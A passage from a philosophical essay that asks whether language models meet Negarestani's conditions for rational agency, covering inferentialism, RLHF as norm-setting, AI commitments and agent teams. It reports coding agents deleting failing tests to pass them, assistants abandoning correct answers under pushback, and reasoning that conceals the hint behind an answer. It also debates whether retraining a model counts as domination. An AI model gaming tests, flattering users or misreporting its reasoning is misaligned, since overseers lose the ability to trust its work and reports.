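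Lecomte tries to connect ludics with norms by reading positive actions as commitments and negative actions as entitlements. He adds Brandom's idea of a scorekeeper, who tracks each speaker's commitments and either acknowledges her claims or declines to. This is a natural way to read the dialogue about the bus, but a scorekeeper who can treat D as committed to something already understands norms. Ludics therefore leaves open how automata first come to treat a failure to answer as a mistake.

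### Do the norms of Geist have to converge?

Hilan Bensusan (2020) objects in *Geist and Ge-Stell* that Negarestani's Geist requires everyone's norms to converge on a single order of reason, whereas reasoning tends to make norms diverge. Reasons matter only where there are alternatives, and people can always go on following a rule in slightly different ways. Bensusan therefore expects thinking to produce several intelligences with different norms.

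In ludics, by contrast, "converge" means only that one exchange reaches an end. The two senses are independent. Suppose one mathematician proves that a number with a certain property exists, and another, who accepts such proofs only when they show how to find the number, asks which number it is. The first admits that she cannot say. Their exchange has converged in Girard's sense, but they may never agree on a standard of proof. Conversely, D and E may agree on every rule for using colour words and still diverge over orange because D has no answer ready. Ludics does not require a community to end up with one set of norms, so Bensusan's objection has to be about Geist itself.

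In Bensusan's thought experiment, people teach a machine to calculate the digits of π and then leave it unsupervised. The machine trains other devices, which begin to check one another's work. If following a rule requires supervision by our community, which Bensusan calls Geist-A, these devices are not doing mathematics. Yet a visitor might find them producing exactly the digits we expect. They might also have developed a different rule that we could not recognise as a rule. Bensusan concludes that there could be a second community of reasoners, Geist-B, and that Negarestani can rule it out only by denying that there are any rules or reasons beyond those we can recognise.

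Negarestani can accept much of this. Since he makes no particular agent the judge of a concept, the devices may be following a rule even if we don't recognize that they are. They correct one another, which is his main requirement for a community. Bensusan also notes that Negarestani writes of mind's "histories" in the plural. Negarestani can therefore accept a Geist-B whose mathematics we don't yet understand, provided we could learn it.

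Negarestani cannot admit a community of devices that we could never understand, because he holds that it must be possible to make intelligence intelligible. Bensusan is right that this is a substantial commitment, and nothing in ludics supports it. If the devices met one another's challenges by rules that would always look to us like mere regularities, their exchanges would converge as well as ours do. Negarestani's argument that intelligence needs a community does not require him to exclude these devices, since they would form a community themselves.

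## Do language models meet Negarestani's conditions?

The algorithms Negarestani had in mind when he published *Intelligence and Spirit* in 2018 each did a single job, whereas a language model does many. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. An AI agent is a model that can also use tools and carry out long tasks without help at each step. Such systems can list what follows from "red", so that simple test no longer distinguishes machines from people.

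### What Negarestani has said about current AI

A year after ChatGPT appeared, Negarestani discussed AGI, imagination and the limits of computation in *Human is Not a Thing* (2023), an episode of the Disintegrator podcast. He returned to AI at the end of the December 2025 essay against Land, published by Triple Ampersand. He writes there that people act without fully knowing where they come from, yet are still responsible for where they go. A model is the inverse, because its developers can describe how they made it, but it has no memory of that origin and "projects futures it cannot want". For instance, it can draft a ten-year plan for a city without caring what happens there.

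Negarestani does not argue for his claim that models "cannot want", and it fits poorly with his functionalism. He should specify what a model lacks, since he set the mind-preservationists the same test. Part of what wanting does is keep a person working towards a goal when obstacles arise, and agents that spend hours repairing software do that too. If he means something more, it is probably that someone who wants a thing has to answer for wanting it. His complaint is then about answerability, which his theory does cover.

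In October 2026, Negarestani wrote about autonomous systems in *A Darkness unto Itself*, published in TripleAmpersand Journal. It replies to *The Superdark Factory*, a paper whose authors include his podcast hosts. Jay (2026), one of the co-authors, describes the factory as a company with no people inside that decides what to make, how to make it and why. Its architect sets the conditions under which it organises itself, then gives up control of its inner workings. Jay and the other co-authors hope it will find things worth making that nobody could have asked for.

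Negarestani answers that a system can act, and even reconfigure itself, without being a rational agent. He thinks contemporary AI shows how "operational agency can intensify" in this way without the integration he associates with sapience. But he also rejects an argument that would set the standard for rational agency too high. The paper argues that no part of the factory could form a working model of the whole, so something outside must determine its identity. Negarestani replies that partial self-models may be enough for local revision. A rational agent needs only "some capacity to reopen the terms under which action was organized". By this standard, a language model doesn't need to be able to inspect its billions of parameters, just as a person doesn't need to be able to inspect her neurons.

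Coding agents told to make a program pass its tests have satisfied the instruction by deleting the tests that fail. They have also questioned the instruction itself, by reporting that the tests measure the wrong thing and proposing better ones. The second behaviour is some evidence of what Negarestani is looking for, though an agent might have learned to make such proposals only because people reward them.

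### Raised on a community's language

Models meet the formation condition in a loose sense, since nearly everything they can say comes from what people have written. But S and M could see the monolith and correct K on the spot, while a model learns mostly from records of other people's claims and corrections. In conversation, a model can also respond to correction directly. If a user points out that the red has blue mixed into it, the model can change its answer to purple and correctly infer what follows.

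In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Negarestani describes a concept as "a learned way of making tractable moves". Someone who has the concept knows what to notice, what follows, what would count as evidence and what should trigger a revision. Current models can do much of this for a great many words. That description makes it hard to deny that they have any grasp of concepts.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further and argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits these models better than rival theories do. They begin with material inferences, which are good because of what the words mean, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". Sellars and Brandom think this step is complete as it stands, while many logicians think it relies on a hidden premise that all apples are fruit. Sellars and Brandom also regard formal logic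 as derived from inferences that speakers already make. A language model learns the step about apples from text, along with whatever logic it acquires, whereas programmers wrote logical rules into older AI systems by hand.

Critics of inferentialism have long objected that it mixes facts into meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pointed out that someone might infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", although danger is not part of the meaning of either "brown" or "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way as "all bachelors are unmarried", and that nothing in its training data marks one as a fact about cows and the other as a fact about words. The philosopher W. V. Quine had already doubted that anyone could cleanly separate these two kinds of fact.

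Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth fits Negarestani less well. They note that if someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training data with "apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably say the latter. They conclude that truth for a conversational model consists in the agreement it reaches with the people it deals with. Negarestani denies that agreement is the final standard, because a whole community can be wrong about apples. Arai and Tsugawa also limit their argument to models that handle only text, which fit a version of inferentialism that leaves out perception, whereas Brandom's version includes it. Many current models also accept images, so a user could show them a picture of an apple.

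### Do ratings amount to norms?

Arai and Tsugawa find norms in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred, y₂ the answer they rejected, and r the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ gives about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

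Arai and Tsugawa interpret a poor rating as a sanction, much as a community might sanction someone who misuses a word. But the formula uses only which answer people preferred, so a rater who chooses an answer because it is true has the same effect on the score as one who chooses it because it is flattering. Brandom himself warned against explaining norms as trained regularities, because doing so loses the difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

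Arai and Tsugawa respond with a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An observer at a junction might record only that cars stop when the light is red, while a driver treats the light as a reason to stop. The same practice can therefore be a physical regularity to an observer and a norm to its participants. This is a good answer to the claim that norms cannot exist in a physical system, but it does not show that a model occupies the driver's position. The raters treat norms as reasons, while the model might only behave in ways that match them. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models are sapient.

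Murray Shanahan is more sceptical in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024). If you ask a model who first walked on the Moon, it will answer "Neil Armstrong", but in Shanahan's view you have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in human writing. He argues that a model on its own has no notion of truth, because it cannot do what we do with that notion, such as check a belief against the world. This objection is weaker against an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code.

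### Commitments that last

Suppose a model gives the time of the last train as 22:10 on Monday, and as 21:40 in a new conversation on Tuesday. A person who did this would owe you an explanation. Without access to Monday's conversation, the model has no earlier answer to explain. It might apologise if you showed it a transcript, but it might also apologise if you had invented the transcript.

Many developers have given their models a memory. That helps, but memory alone does not make a commitment binding. A person who remembers every promise and ignores them is unreliable, and a diary would not change that. Someone with amnesia can still be bound by her promises if she reads them in her diary and keeps them. It matters more that a speaker gives up a claim only when there is reason to.

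Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked five AI assistants factual questions, then replied that they didn't think the answer was right. The assistants often abandoned correct answers. In the bus example, this would be like withdrawing "that's red" because a friend frowned, when nobody had mentioned a red lamp. Retracting a claim is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is bound by reasons, unless it does so more often after a good objection than after mere disagreement. Companies have since replaced the assistants in this study, but this comparison is still the right test.

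The reasons a model gives for an answer may also differ from what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

People also give mistaken accounts of their own motives. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason. We don't exclude those shoppers from the space of reasons, so a mistaken account of one's motives cannot be enough to exclude a model. But a shopper who learns about the experiment can take it into account next time, and her friends can remind her of it. A model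 could do the same only if memory or further training carried the lesson into its later conversations.

At present, someone else is usually responsible for the commitments that a model's words create. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot was probably simpler than a current model, but the same arrangement still holds for most AI products.

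Language models thus satisfy more of Negarestani's conditions than any AI system that existed when he wrote the book. The case is weakest that they keep commitments across conversations and give them up only for good reasons. This weakness might be temporary, since his functionalism is compatible with an artificial system that does both.

### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib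 communities certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Neither this imagined case nor the next is Negarestani's, but his criterion applies to both. The proof is as public as a justification can be, because anyone can run the checker, and whether a step is correct does not depend on how it seems to the model, the mathematician or a rater. This challenges the argument for a community, which relied on other speakers to distinguish being right from seeming right, since here a program can make most of those distinctions. But people wrote Lean's rules, and someone still has to judge whether the formal statement being proved expresses the conjecture, which no checker can settle.

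A proof of this length may still be intelligible by Negarestani's standard, even though someone reading one line per second without sleep would need about 116 days to finish it. He asks that everything stay open to "reconstruction, contestation, and correction", not that it be transparent in advance. A reader can challenge any line, and other mathematicians could look for a shorter version. If they cut the proof to 80,000 lines, the same reader could finish it in a day.

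Still, a valid proof can come from a system that is not a rational agent. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, and nobody credited the machine with reasons of its own. The model in the example does far more than work through a list people gave it, so its proof would be much better evidence of mathematical reasoning. But Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, so a successful check would not establish that the model is a rational agent.

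One would have to question the prover to learn about it. Suppose the conjecture were the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function used to study the prime numbers. The corresponding hypothesis is false for a similar function, named after Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn, so a questioner could ask where the proof uses something that this second function lacks. A system that could answer, defend the answer against follow-up questions and admit when an explanation had failed would be giving reasons in Negarestani's sense. Being able to produce the formal proof makes such answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

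### Teams of agents

If a single model falls short, perhaps several could form a community. In a hypothetical team of agents writing software, each can read the others' work and criticise it in a group chat. But each leaves security flaws to the others, so nobody looks for them and a serious one gets through. The developer then names one agent as safety lead, and the checking improves.

These agents share a language and can challenge one another, but they let the flaw pass. So on Negarestani's view, interaction is not enough for a well-functioning normative community. In the 2025 essay, he uses a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to make a similar point about concurrent systems. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, nobody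 ever eats. They need a protocol, which more of the same interaction will not give them.

This behaviour does not show that the agents have no norms, because people behave in much the same way. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the victim's voice cut out. Students who believed four others were listening also knew that somebody ought to help, but only 31 per cent of them reported it in that time.

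The remedy, appointing a safety lead, is just as ambiguous. It creates a role with duties, which is how a human team might solve the problem, but it also adds words to the agents' instructions, and those words might simply make checking more likely. A better test would be what happens when the lead neglects the job. If the other agents noticed, objected that checking was the lead's responsibility, and replaced the lead when it had no good excuse, they would be treating the role as a norm. It would be even more impressive if a team invented the role without anyone suggesting it.

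### What would people owe such an agent?

Negarestani thinks that being human, in the sense that matters for rights, is a "normative entitlement" that isn't exclusive to any species. Anything that can enter the space of judgement can acquire it. On his view, those who identify a new rational agent owe it recognition, freedom from domination and "refusal of slavery in new guises", and nobody may treat it as a tool if it can bind itself by norms.

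This ground for moral standing differs from the capacity to suffer, which is the ground people usually discuss for animals. A machine could qualify under Negarestani's rule without feeling anything. The rule does not protect newborn babies or creatures that suffer but cannot reason, so it should not be the only basis for moral protection.

Negarestani objects to giving authority to a machine that cannot bind itself by norms, because nobody could cross-examine it. An AI company might respond by building a machine that can be held to its reasons, but it could then no longer treat that machine as a tool. The company's claim to own the machine would weaken as the machine more fully qualified for authority.

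Retraining raises a related problem. Developers now change a model's values by adjusting its parameters, which looks like domination if the model is a rational agent. They might compare it to education, since parents also shape children who have not consented. But education is supposed to produce someone who can refuse further teaching. Negarestani insists that powerful systems stay open to correction, so he would need to say when people should correct such an agent by persuading it instead of retraining it.
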